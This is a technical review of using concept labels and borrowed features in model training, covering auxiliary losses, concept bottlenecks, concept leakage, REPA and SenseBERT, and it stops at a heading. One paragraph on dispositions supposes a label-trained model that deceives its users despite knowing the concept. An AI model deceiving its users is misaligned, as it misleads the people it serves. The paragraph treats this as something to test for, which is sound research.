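# Concept labels in pretraining: effects on data efficiency, internal representations and values

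## How labels enter pretraining and how their effect is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers train it in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and longer stage, the network learns to predict large amounts of mostly unlabelled text, much of it from the web. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant that behaves as its developers intend.

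A concept label is an annotation that marks a human-understandable property as present in a word, passage, document or image. For example, a web page might be labeled "biology" or a sentence "sarcastic". Labels that describe a whole document, such as its web address, topic or quality score, are called metadata. Ordinary pretraining does not supply any of these labels. Researchers add them for one or more of three reasons: to reach a given standard with less text, to make the model's internal workings easier to interpret, or to instill particular values in the model.

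Researchers want models to learn from less text because, if current trends continue, text will run short before computation does. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold.

Developers already label pretraining data in bulk, often to filter it. For *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model with 196 billion parameters (adjustable weights), StepFun scored each web document with six small classifiers, sorted the documents into quality tiers and discarded the two lowest. Filtering uses labels before training starts, whereas concept-labelled pretraining uses them while the network is learning.

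### The loss that ordinary pretraining minimises

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Take the sentence "The enzyme stops working above 60 degrees." The network reads "The enzyme stops working above" and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If it gives the token that really comes next a probability of 0.3, the loss at that position is −log 0.3, about 1.2. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would be about 0.1. The training loss is the average over all T tokens:

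L_main = −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the network assigned to it given the tokens before it. After each batch of text, the training algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Researchers often report the exponential of this loss, called perplexity. A perplexity of 13 means the network's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens.

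No term in the formula refers to biology. The network will represent the topic of the sentence only to the extent that this helps it predict tokens.

### Five places where a label can act

Now suppose that someone has labelled the enzyme sentence *biology*.

The simplest way to use a label is to put it in the input, which is called conditioning. Developers write "Topic: biology" before the sentence, and the network predicts the same tokens as before, but given the label. Each term of the loss becomes −log p(x_t | c, x_1 … x_{t−1}), where c is the label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) conditioned on web addresses and left the address's own tokens out of the loss, because including them slightly hurt results in early tests. They trained the last 10 per cent of each run on text without addresses, because a conditioned model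 can come to depend on a label that ordinary users will never type.

Developers can also ask the network to predict the label. It reads the whole sentence, and a small extra output has to produce *biology* from the network's representation, meaning the vector of activations that it computes at some layer. The total loss is

L = L_main + λ · L_aux

where L_aux is an auxiliary loss (here −log of the probability that the extra output gives to *biology*) and λ is a weight that the developers choose. At λ = 0 this is ordinary pretraining. At a very large λ the network becomes a topic classifier that models text on the side. Nobody needs the label once training is over, and developers can drop the extra output.

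A stricter design, the concept bottleneck, turns the sentence into a list of scores, one for *biology* and one for each other concept, and computes the next token only from those scores. It also needs an auxiliary loss to make the score named *biology* correspond to biology. This design is appealing because a person can set that score to zero and see how the prediction changes.

With an extra output, the network can store the topic anywhere and in any form. To put it in a known place, developers can choose a fixed vector v for *biology* in advance and add a penalty, such as L_aux = 1 − cos(h, v), that shrinks as the sentence's representation h aligns with v. They can later try adding v to the representation to get more biology in the output, or subtracting it to get less. This is a form of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour at inference without retraining.

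A label can also determine which weights are updated, without changing the inputs or the loss. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by multiplying the gradient by a mask, usually of ones and zeros, chosen according to the label. The network predicts the enzyme sentence as usual, but the resulting update changes only the weights set aside for *biology*. Developers can later try to remove that knowledge from the model by deleting those weights.

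### Why an extra target can save data

Many different models can fit the same finite training text. Given a sentence about proteins unfolding above 60 degrees, a model can predict the words well by learning that heat unfolds proteins, or by learning only that "above 60" tends to precede "degrees". An additional training target, such as a concept label, helps if models that learned only the word pattern predict it incorrectly.

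A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a wrong candidate gives the right answer on 99 per cent of inputs. If it is judged on answers alone, it has an 82 per cent chance of getting through 20 examples without a mistake, and reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes about 458 examples. If each example also has a label, and the candidate gets both answer and label right only 80 per cent of the time, reducing the chance to 1 per cent takes about 21 examples.

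Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. Their labels are the intermediate steps of a computation (a "chain of thought"), and the learner's score depends only on the final answer. For a finite set H of candidates, one of which is correct on both answers and steps, the number of examples that suffices for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is

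m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

I(ε) depends on the wrong candidate that is hardest to rule out. Of all candidates whose answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time, this is the one that most often matches the correct candidate on both answer and steps, and I(ε) is −log of its matching rate. Without the labels, ε replaces I(ε), so one labelled example is worth I(ε)/ε unlabelled ones. In simulations, labels cut the number of examples required by a factor of 100 to 1,000 for small automata whose every internal state the learner could see, and by a factor of about 5 for a simple rule that generates symbols one at a time.

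These are toy problems with perfect labels, and a topic tag on a web page provides far less information than a full trace of a computation. The theorem describes a mechanism but does not predict how labels will affect language models.

Practitioners had used the mechanism long before. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained a small network to rank pneumonia patients by their risk of dying, using 30 measurements available before admission to hospital. The records also held 35 laboratory results that doctors usually obtain only after admission. A new patient would not have these results yet, so Caruana used them as extra outputs instead of inputs. This reduced errors in identifying low-risk patients by roughly 6 to 12 per cent, although with ten trials the difference was statistically significant at only three of the five cut-offs. With a different learning method, training without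 the extra outputs needed about 50 per cent more patients to match the performance of training with them.

Caruana also tested whether extra outputs help simply by adding noise or using up spare capacity, a possibility that bears on any claim of this kind. Caruana shuffled the extra targets among the training cases, which keeps those side effects but destroys the information, and the advantage disappeared.

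Another of Caruana's experiments shows that it matters whether extra information is given to the network as an input or as an output to predict. On a function built for the purpose, adding one extra quantity as an input left the error almost unchanged (0.0647, against 0.0648 without it), while adding it as an output lowered the error slightly, to 0.0631. The quantity was uncorrelated with the answer, but predicting it forced the network to decode two hidden numbers that the main task also needed.

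Go provides a larger example. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that learns by playing against itself. Each game yields one noisy bit about who was winning, but the rules determine the winner from finer facts, namely who owns each point on the board at the end and the score difference. Wu trained the network to predict these too. The ownership loss, averaged over the board, had the same weight as the loss on the result (1.5), and two score terms had weights of 0.02 each. When a player loses by misjudging one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership target produces a large error in that corner and small ones elsewhere.

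Wu then removed one component at a time in training runs of about two days. Without the ownership and score targets, KataGo's Elo rating after the same amount of self-play was 1139 instead of 1329, a gap at which the stronger side wins about three games in four. The reduced program needed 1.65 times as much training as the full program to reach that lower rating. None of the other five removals had as large an effect. Wu's rule of thumb is that predicting sub-events is likely to help whenever the desired target is a sum or a logical combination of them. It is much less clear whether the next token is related to a topic label in this way.

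### When it cannot

A label eliminates no candidates if every surviving candidate already predicts it correctly. In the formula above, I(ε) is then roughly ε, and the label doesn't reduce the data needed. The tag *biology* on a long article about enzymes is probably close to this case, since any network that predicts the article passably can already identify its topic. Labels should help more when the text doesn't make the property clear, or when the network would otherwise learn it late in training.

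The opposite failure is a label that pulls the weights the wrong way. Write g_main and g_aux for the gradients of the two losses. A small step of size η changes the main loss by about

−η · (‖g_main‖² + λ · g_main·g_aux)

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the second term is negative, and with a large enough λ the step makes next-token prediction worse. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) proposes applying the auxiliary gradient only when it also lowers the main loss, and focuses on tasks that help early in training and hurt later. *Auxiliary Task Update Decomposition* (2021) splits the auxiliary gradient into parts that lower, raise or don't change the main loss, and weights each part separately.

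However, *ForkMerge* (2023) reports no strong correlation between gradient conflict and harm to the main task, and the harm was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed. The product g_main·g_aux describes only how the next step affects the loss on the training data. The goal is good performance on new data, which a conflicting gradient can improve by reducing overfitting.

Learning to predict a label may also take up too much of a model's capacity. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict a two-digit quality score after each document. The model learned to predict the score very accurately, but its benchmark average was 46.8, barely above the 46.7 from ordinary training. Predicting a one-digit version of the score raised the average to 47.1. They suspect that the finer task crowded out other learning.

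### Counting what a label saves

The data saving of a method is the share of training tokens that it saves when it matches the score of ordinary training:

data saving = 1 − (tokens with labels / tokens without labels)

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens with web addresses attached. It averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens. This is a saving of one third of the data (1 − 160/240). Equivalently, ordinary training needed 50 per cent more data, so Caruana's 50 per cent is also a saving of one third.

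*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes the number of unique tokens, U, from the number of tokens the network processes, D = U × N_E, where N_E is the number of passes over the data. A method can reduce U without changing D by making more passes over a smaller dataset.

Computation should be measured separately from data, because a method that saves one may not save the other. Kim and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match their best recipe, a data saving of about 81 per cent. But their recipe averages the outputs of many large models, each trained over the same text several times, and the estimate applies in the limit of unlimited computation. That tradeoff might suit a laboratory short of text, but not one short of processors. For Gao and colleagues, the savings in data and computation are nearly the same, because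 training on a labelled token takes almost exactly as much computation as training on an unlabelled one.

Some labels already exist or are easy to derive. Ownership in Go follows from the rules, Caruana's laboratory results were already on file, and web addresses come with the crawl. Most concepts have no such source, so a second model has to read the corpus and annotate it. By the usual rule of thumb, reading a token takes a model about a third of the computation of training on it. If a model of the same size as the one in training had labelled those 160 billion tokens, the total computation would be only 11 per cent below that of the 240-billion-token run. With a labelling model one and a half times as large, the saving would be zero. Developers can reuse labels in later runs, which spreads the labelling computation across them, but a reported data saving is incomplete without that computation.

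### When perplexity and benchmarks disagree

Whether labels save data also depends on which score is used. The two models of Gao and colleagues tie on benchmarks, but the labelled one has a worse perplexity, 13.3 against 12.9. Ordinary training on the same 160 billion tokens reached 13.2, so the labels save no data when the models are compared by perplexity.

There are decent reasons to trust perplexity. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes trained under different strategies for stretching limited data, and their benchmark results followed a single curve when plotted against validation loss. Benchmark accuracy is also noisier than perplexity. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that it varies considerably from one checkpoint to the next, especially in small models. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, though they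 argue that the variance is low. Half of their net gain over ordinary training on the same number of tokens comes from a single benchmark, OpenBookQA.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, describes evidence that models of equal perplexity have equal capabilities as long as the pretraining data stays fixed, and adding labels changes the data. Even with the same data, models with similar pretraining loss sometimes differed in reasoning accuracy after further training in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026). So the disagreement does not refute a saving measured on benchmarks, but it raises the standard of proof to repeated runs and gains across many tasks.

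Training loss is an even less reliable guide when the label is part of the input. A web address often contains words from the page, and Fan and colleagues attribute the faster fall in loss they saw with addresses to the network copying those words from the address.

### Learning faster, representing differently, acting differently

Data saving is evidence that a model learns faster. It leaves open what has changed inside the network, and for that researchers mostly use probes. A probe is a small classifier that they train on the representations of a frozen model to test what information these contain. In its linear form it computes

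ŷ = g(W·h + b)

where h is the representation of, say, the enzyme sentence, W and b are the probe's own weights, g turns the result into a prediction and ŷ is the predicted label. If the probe recovers *biology* from sentences that it has not met before, the information is there in readable form. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, this does not establish that the model uses it. The information may be a leftover from earlier processing.

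Researchers can misread both high and low probe scores. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), reports the concern that a complex probe may infer features that the network itself never uses. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to train the same probe on randomised labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. It also notes that a linear probe's failure is only weak evidence that a property is absent, since the property may be present in a form that no linear probe can read. A network pretrained to predict the label *biology* will almost by construction pass a probe for *biology*, so a probe for a property that the labels never named is a better test of whether the network's representations have improved in general.

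The most ambitious claim concerns dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way across situations. If developers label every deceptive passage in the corpus as *deceptive*, the model may need less text to learn what deception is, and a probe may detect the concept with near-perfect accuracy. The model could still deceive its users, because it can use its knowledge of deception to deceive as well as to avoid deceiving. Researchers therefore have to test whether the model deceives when doing so would be to its advantage, in situations unlike the labelled passages. They also have to repeat the tests after post-training, which may strengthen the tendency or erase it.

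## Image models trained with concept labels or borrowed features

Early direct evidence that concept labels can save data comes from image classifiers. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design, the concept bottleneck, in which a network scores a set of concepts and bases its answer only on those scores. The paper applied this design to two tasks. In the first, the network predicts 112 yes-or-no attributes of a bird in a photograph, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then names the species. The dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. In the second, the network predicts ten findings from a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and then grades the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3. This dataset has 36,369 X-rays, for which radiologists supplied both the findings and the grades.

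### Three ways to train a bottleneck

To turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and added a loss that pulls each unit toward its label. Call the part of the network that turns an image into concept scores g, and the part that turns those scores into an answer f. They trained the two parts in three ways:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the answers with the true labels as its input. In use, f receives g's imperfect scores, which it never met in training.
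- Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's scores, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_answer + λ · L_concepts. Errors in the answer now change g too, so the scores can drift away from their labels if that improves the answer.

They compared these with an ordinary network, and with an ordinary network that had to predict the concepts as an auxiliary loss.

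| Training | Knee X-rays: root-mean-square error in the grade | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network with auxiliary loss | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network on the knee task and worse on the bird task. The auxiliary loss helped on both tasks and gave the best result on birds. However, users can't change the answer of a model trained this way by editing a concept, because the model doesn't compute its answer from the concepts.

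### How much data the bottleneck saved

Koh and colleagues then retrained the models on random subsets of the data. On the knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about 25 per cent of the data performed about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. There was no comparable reduction in the data needed for birds. The joint bottleneck did slightly better than the ordinary network when there were few photographs, and the other two bottlenecks did worse at every dataset size.

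The difference between the tasks makes sense because radiologists use findings like these to assign the arthritis grade, so the concepts come close to determining the answer. Wu's rule of thumb from Go predicts a large benefit in this situation. The bird attributes provided much less new information. Crowdworkers had labelled them inconsistently, so the team took a majority vote within each species and gave every photograph of that species the same list. The attribute labels therefore add information about which species resemble each other, but nothing about an individual photograph beyond what its species name already implies.

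A rough calculation for linear models points the same way. Suppose there are k concepts and d input measurements, and the labels for concepts and answers contain random noise with variances σ_C² and σ_Y². With many training examples, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, relative to that of direct prediction, is at most

((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

A bottleneck saves the most data when there are few concepts and their labels have little noise. With 10 concepts, 1,000 measurements and concept labels whose noise variance is a tenth of the answer's, the bottleneck's avoidable error is about a tenth of that of a model trained directly on the answers. Avoidable error in linear regression is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the bottleneck would need about a tenth of the data. If the concept labels are as noisy as the answers, its avoidable error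 rises to about half of the direct model's.

The 75 per cent saving is in X-rays, not labels. Each X-ray in the bottleneck's training set is labelled with a grade and ten findings, so a quarter of the X-rays has 2.75 times as many labels as the full set has with grades alone. This is still worthwhile when X-rays are scarce and a radiologist has to look at each one anyway. Both networks also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, so the saving applies to adapting a pretrained network and not to pretraining.

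### What changed inside the network

The labels made the concepts easier to read. Linear probes that Koh and colleagues trained on the ordinary bird classifier got 9 per cent of attributes wrong, against 3 per cent for the bottleneck's own scores. Replacing the network's scores for two of the ten knee findings with the radiologists' values lowered the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, so the network was using those scores to predict the grade.

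The bottleneck models also made fewer errors when image backgrounds changed. In a modified bird dataset, each species appeared against its own kind of background during training, and the backgrounds were reshuffled for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48 per cent. An attribute such as a black wing occurs in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is a poor predictor of it.

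However, one jointly trained bottleneck model for knees, which used a low concept weight of 0.01, made slightly worse predictions when the researchers replaced its concept scores with the correct values. Its scores no longer measured exactly the concepts they were named after.

### What happens when concepts are missing

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, tested how an incomplete list of concepts affects accuracy. With all 312 attributes in the bird dataset, an ordinary network identified 82.3 per cent of birds correctly, a joint bottleneck 80.1 per cent and a sequential one 76.3 per cent. When they kept only a random tenth of the attributes, about 31, for all photographs, the sequential bottleneck fell to 45.5 per cent and an independent one to 33.6 per cent. The sequential bottleneck also fell from 94.6 to 52.6 per cent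 on animal photographs, and from 47.9 to 19.8 per cent on classifying tumour images by cancer type.

These drops are to be expected, since the design discards whatever its concepts don't cover. Surprisingly, the joint bottleneck still identified 75.2 per cent of birds with the same 31 attributes. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou did better with a model that has a second output, which predicts the species directly from the layer feeding the concept scores, and a loss that pushes the representations of different concepts apart. The model still computes its final answer from the concept scores, yet it reached 82.4 per cent with a tenth of the attributes and 84.1 per cent with all of them.

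If 31 attributes support only 45.5 per cent accuracy when the scores are trained to match their labels, the additional accuracy most likely comes from information about the species that the scores contain but their names don't describe.

### Concept leakage

Researchers call this concept leakage. To see how it arises, suppose a bird belongs to a species if it has at least two of three features: a red wing, a black beak and a long tail. Each feature occurs independently in half of all birds, and only the wing and the beak have labels.

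If the bottleneck passes on only whether the wing is red and whether the beak is black, these two features determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the answer depends on the tail, and the rest of the network can do no better than chance. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, and its average loss on the answer is 0.35 (half of log 2).

But a concept score is a number between 0 and 1, and joint training can use the spare decimals to transmit the tail:

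| Wing | Tail | Score for "red wing" | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | long | 0.95 | red |
| red | short | 0.75 | red |
| not red | long | 0.25 | not red |
| not red | short | 0.05 | not red |

When rounded, the score identifies the wing correctly every time. The rest of the network can also recover the tail from it, so the loss on the answer falls from 0.35 to almost nothing. The average concept loss on this score rises from 0.05 to 0.17, because 0.75 is a less confident answer than 0.95, but the total loss still falls for any λ below about 3. A finer code, with 0.90 in place of 0.75, would raise the concept loss by less.

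This undermines the main attraction of a bottleneck, because a person who sets "red wing" to 1 also unknowingly signals to the rest of the network that the tail is long.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues ran an experiment with this structure on artificial data. They measured performance by the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network given the true labels for two of the three properties scored 0.875, the best possible without the third. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two concepts scored 0.999. Each of its two concept outputs also predicted the missing property, at about 0.75.

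Mahinpei and colleagues found that the problem persists under sequential training, even though g then never receives any signal from the final task. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and every 5, and trained a network to score each image on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct score was always zero, so the concepts held no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network, trained on the scores alone, still told odd from even with 69 per cent accuracy, where 50 per cent is chance. The scores varied slightly from image to image, and this variation correlated with the main way in which the images differed (−0.72 for "is a 4").

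Other remedies also fell short. An extra unlabelled unit, meant to capture whatever the named concepts missed, did not do so reliably and sometimes absorbed information about the labelled concepts. Forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated did not remove other statistical dependence between them. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the extra information in the decimals, but even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than Mahinpei and colleagues expected.

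Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou checked their own model for leakage by rounding its concept scores during training. In the version without the loss that separates concepts, rounding lowered accuracy on birds only from 83.6 to 82.1 per cent, and they concluded that the model did not need leakage to do well. But eight yes-or-no scores are enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and this model had 312. The test shows that the decimals matter little, but not whether each score measures the concept it is named after.

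Leakage remains an open problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls it the most fundamental drawback of learning from concept labels. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues proposed one measure for information about the answer that leaks into the concepts and another for information that leaks between concepts. They found both kinds of leakage in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score. These models matched the ordinary network on birds in Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's comparison, at 82.5 per cent, and leakage may explain some of that accuracy. Whether leakage is always a fault is disputed, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicates.

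### Borrowing features from another network

Concept labels require someone to choose the concepts and annotate the images. A model can instead be trained to match the internal features of an already trained network. These features have no names, but they can be computed for any image.

Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) did this for diffusion models in *Representation Alignment for Generation*. A diffusion model is trained to remove random noise that has been added to pictures. It generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The model has to form some representation of what a picture contains, and Yu and colleagues found that it does so slowly. Even after 7 million training steps, probes recovered object categories much less accurately from the model's representations than from those of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels.

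Their method, REPA, adds a loss that pulls the diffusion model's representation toward DINOv2's. Both networks divide the picture into N patches. Let h_n be the diffusion model's representation of patch n at a chosen layer, computed from the noisy picture, and let y_n be DINOv2's features for the same patch, computed from the clean one. A small trainable network P converts h_n to the format of y_n. The losses are

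L_REPA = −(1/N) · Σ cos(y_n, P(h_n))

L = L_denoise + λ · L_REPA

with λ = 0.5 in most experiments. After training, developers can discard both DINOv2 and P.

Yu and colleagues measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, where lower is better. An ordinary diffusion model with 675 million parameters reached an FID of 8.3 after 7 million training steps. With REPA, the same model reached 7.9 after 400,000 steps, a 17.5-fold speed-up. It processed 94 per cent fewer pictures in total, but the number of different pictures was the same, because both models passed over ImageNet many times. The comparison leaves out the pictures and computation used to train DINOv2.

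### Why borrowed features help

Yu and colleagues attributed the gain to the meaning captured in the encoder's features. In their experiments, encoders whose features were better for recognising objects tended to produce better image generators. One result from a 24-layer model fits this explanation less well. Moving the REPA loss from layer 8 to layer 16 raised the accuracy of probes for object categories from 68.1 to 71.1 per cent but worsened FID from 10.0 to 12.1.

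Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, repeated the comparison with 27 encoders and reached a different conclusion. An encoder's accuracy at recognising ImageNet objects barely predicted the quality of the generator trained with it (the correlation's magnitude was 0.26). Spatial structure, meaning the pattern of similarities between image patches, was a much better predictor. One measure of it subtracts the average similarity of distant patches from that of nearby ones, so it is high when patches of a dog resemble each other and differ from the grass behind it. Four such measures had correlations of about 0.85 to 0.89 with FID.

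PE-Core-G, an encoder with 1.88 billion parameters, recognised 82.8 per cent of objects, and the generator trained with it had an FID of 32.3. A version with 80 million parameters, tuned for spatial tasks, recognised only 53.1 per cent but led to a better FID of about 21. Even hand-designed edge descriptors that predate deep learning gave some improvement over training without alignment.

Correlations across encoders could have other causes, since the encoders differ in many ways, so Singh and colleagues also changed a single encoder. DINOv2 computes one vector that summarises the whole picture, and they added a growing share of it to every patch. Object recognition from the patches improved from 70.7 to 78.5 per cent, but the patches became more alike and FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. They then did the reverse by subtracting the average patch from every patch, and also replaced P with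 a layer that preserves the layout. With PE-Core-G, these two changes lowered FID at 100,000 steps from 32.4 to 18.2. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the main thing the generator learns from the encoder is which parts of a picture belong together.

### Why the benefit fades

REPA helps most early in training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, switched off the extra loss partway through training. Removing it after 100,000 steps gave a worse final result than leaving it on throughout, while removing it after 400,000 steps gave a better one.

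Their explanation is that an encoder built for recognition discards fine texture, such as the exact pattern of a dog's fur, which a generator has to produce. Early in training, the generator benefits from learning the coarse layout, but later the extra loss holds it to a representation without the detail it needs. In support, Wang and colleagues gave the encoder blurred pictures and found that REPA's early benefit was almost unchanged. Blurring preserves the layout, so this agrees with the findings on spatial structure.

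They also compared the gradients of the two losses, as in the product g_main·g_aux above. For pictures with little noise, where the model is adding fine detail, the gradients at first agreed slightly, then became unrelated, and after 400,000 steps opposed each other. This is weaker evidence, because the early agreement was tiny (cosines between 0.006 and 0.07 at 100,000 steps) and *ForkMerge* found no strong link between opposed gradients and harm.

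Wang and colleagues also combined REPA with a second loss that copies the encoder's attention patterns, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. They turned both losses off after 250,000 steps. At 500,000 steps this model had an FID of 5.3, against 8.1 for one that kept both losses, but at 400,000 steps it had been worse, at 7.3 against 5.5. Because the scores vary this much between checkpoints, the exact benefit of stopping is uncertain. Yu and colleagues' model kept improving with REPA left on, reaching an FID of 6.4 after 1 million steps and 5.9 after 4 million.

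### Captions as a training-only target

*TextTeacher* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) used text as an extra training target for ImageNet classifiers. One model wrote a short caption for each picture, and a frozen text encoder turned the caption into a vector. The classifier had an extra output, used only in training, and an extra loss that was lower when this output was closer to the vector for the picture's own caption than to the vectors for the other captions in the batch.

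Accuracy rose for all 15 networks tested, usually by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. The largest gain, 2.7 points, may be partly due to chance, because that network's baseline accuracy varied by more than 2 points between runs. When half of the training labels were deliberately wrong, captions raised accuracy from 63.2 to 71.6 per cent.

Nauen and colleagues also varied the text, which directly tests the principle that a label has to add information. Captions raised the accuracy of a small network from 77.5 to 78.3 per cent. When they used the name of the object's category as the text, accuracy was 77.4 per cent, no better than with no text. The classifier was already learning to predict that category, so the name was redundant.

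The effect came early here too, and keeping the caption loss for only the first half of training gave nearly all the benefit. Unlike with REPA, keeping it to the end did no harm. Switching it off in the last third made results worse, perhaps because the network had too little time to readjust. Captions did not help networks that had already been pretrained, and sometimes hurt them.

Captioning ImageNet took 69 hours on one processor, about as much computation as 135 further passes over the data with a mid-sized network. Nauen and colleagues reused the captions in many experiments, so the captioning time averaged 26 minutes per training run. A developer who trains a single model would need the full 69 hours.

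### From images to text

Several of these gains depend on conditions that don't hold for language models. Ten findings nearly determine an arthritis grade, but no list of named concepts comes close to determining the next word. A bottleneck for language must therefore use an incomplete list, and leakage is worst when the list is incomplete. The same problem arises on a far larger scale in Steerling-8B, a language model trained on 33,000 labelled concepts.

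REPA helps because image models are slow to learn object recognition from removing noise, and DINOv2 can already recognise objects. Language models have no equally obvious teacher, because many of the best text representations come from other language models. A smaller language model can supply targets, but a larger student might soon surpass it. Image models also train on the same pictures tens or hundreds of times, whereas language models typically read most of their text only once or a few times. Any benefit that extra targets bring by preventing overfitting would therefore be smaller in language pretraining.

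The results on timing seem more likely to transfer, since they appeared in both a generator and a classifier, with different targets. They support adding labels from the start of pretraining rather than to a finished model. They are less clear on when to stop, which developers would have to test for each kind of label. Developers would also have to test the choice of target, because the encoders that were best at recognising objects were often poor teachers for image generation. A high probe score is therefore not enough reason to copy a network's features into a language model.

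## Word meanings as prediction targets

Dictionaries are a ready-made source of concept labels for text. Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2019), in *SenseBERT*, used one to pretrain a version of BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018. BERT's training software hides about 15 per cent of the words in a passage, and the network predicts each one from the words on both sides. SenseBERT also predicts the hidden word's broad category of meaning.

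The categories come from WordNet, a database in which lexicographers have sorted English word senses into 45 "supersenses", such as food, animal, artifact and person. Levine and colleagues chose these coarse categories because finer distinctions between senses are often arbitrary.

### Words with several possible categories

Nobody had marked which sense each word in the training text carries. A sword is always an artifact, but "bass" can mean a food, an animal, an artifact (the guitar) or a person (the singer). Levine and colleagues therefore looked up the set A(w) of all categories that WordNet allows for a word w, and trained the network to put its probability somewhere in that set:

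L_allowed = −log Σ p(s | context), summed over the categories s in A(w)

The paper's example is three sentences: "This bass is delicious", "This chocolate is delicious" and "This pickle is delicious". When the noun is hidden, all three are the same input. Chocolate can be a food or an attribute, and a pickle can be a food or a state (of being in trouble). Food is the category all three words share, so a network that predicts food is right every time. Over a large corpus, the wrong labels should cancel out.

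Early in training, though, the network might settle on one wrong category for a word, and L_allowed would not penalise it as long as that category was in the set. A second term guards against this:

L_reg = −(1/|A(w)|) · Σ log p(s | context)

This term is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the allowed categories, so none is ruled out until other contexts favour one. The training software adds both terms to the ordinary loss. It also hides half of the single-category words in each passage, because words like "sword" give an unambiguous signal.

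### What SenseBERT gained

Levine and colleagues trained a base model, which extends BERT's 110 million parameters, and a large one, which extends its 340 million.

| Test | BERT, base | SenseBERT, base | BERT, large | SenseBERT, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a word's supersense, network frozen | 65.1 | 75.6 | 67.3 | 79.5 |
| Naming a word's supersense, after further training | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
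| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | not reported | 70.3 | 69.6 | 72.1 |
| GLUE, a collection of general language tasks | 77.5 | 77.9 | not reported | not reported |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks because it comes from a linear probe for the same labels that SenseBERT learned to predict. The two-sentence test is also close to the training target, since its "different" pairs use a word in two different supersenses. The two models score about the same on GLUE, the broadest test. The advantage on supersenses also shrinks once both models train on 226,036 labelled examples, from 12 points to less than 3 for the large model.

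The gains are also hard to attribute to the prediction target alone. SenseBERT's input includes the possible categories of every visible word, so the model conditions on labels as well as predicting them. Only the GLUE comparison used a BERT trained on the same text. SenseBERT's vocabulary is also twice as large as BERT's, but this seems to matter little, because a version with the original vocabulary scored 82.7 on supersenses after further training, against 83.0 with the larger one.

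Levine and colleagues expected the category inputs to help most with rare words, because the network can apply what it has learned about their categories. That would reduce the amount of training data needed, but they did not train on smaller corpora to measure this effect.

### Accepting synonyms as correct answers

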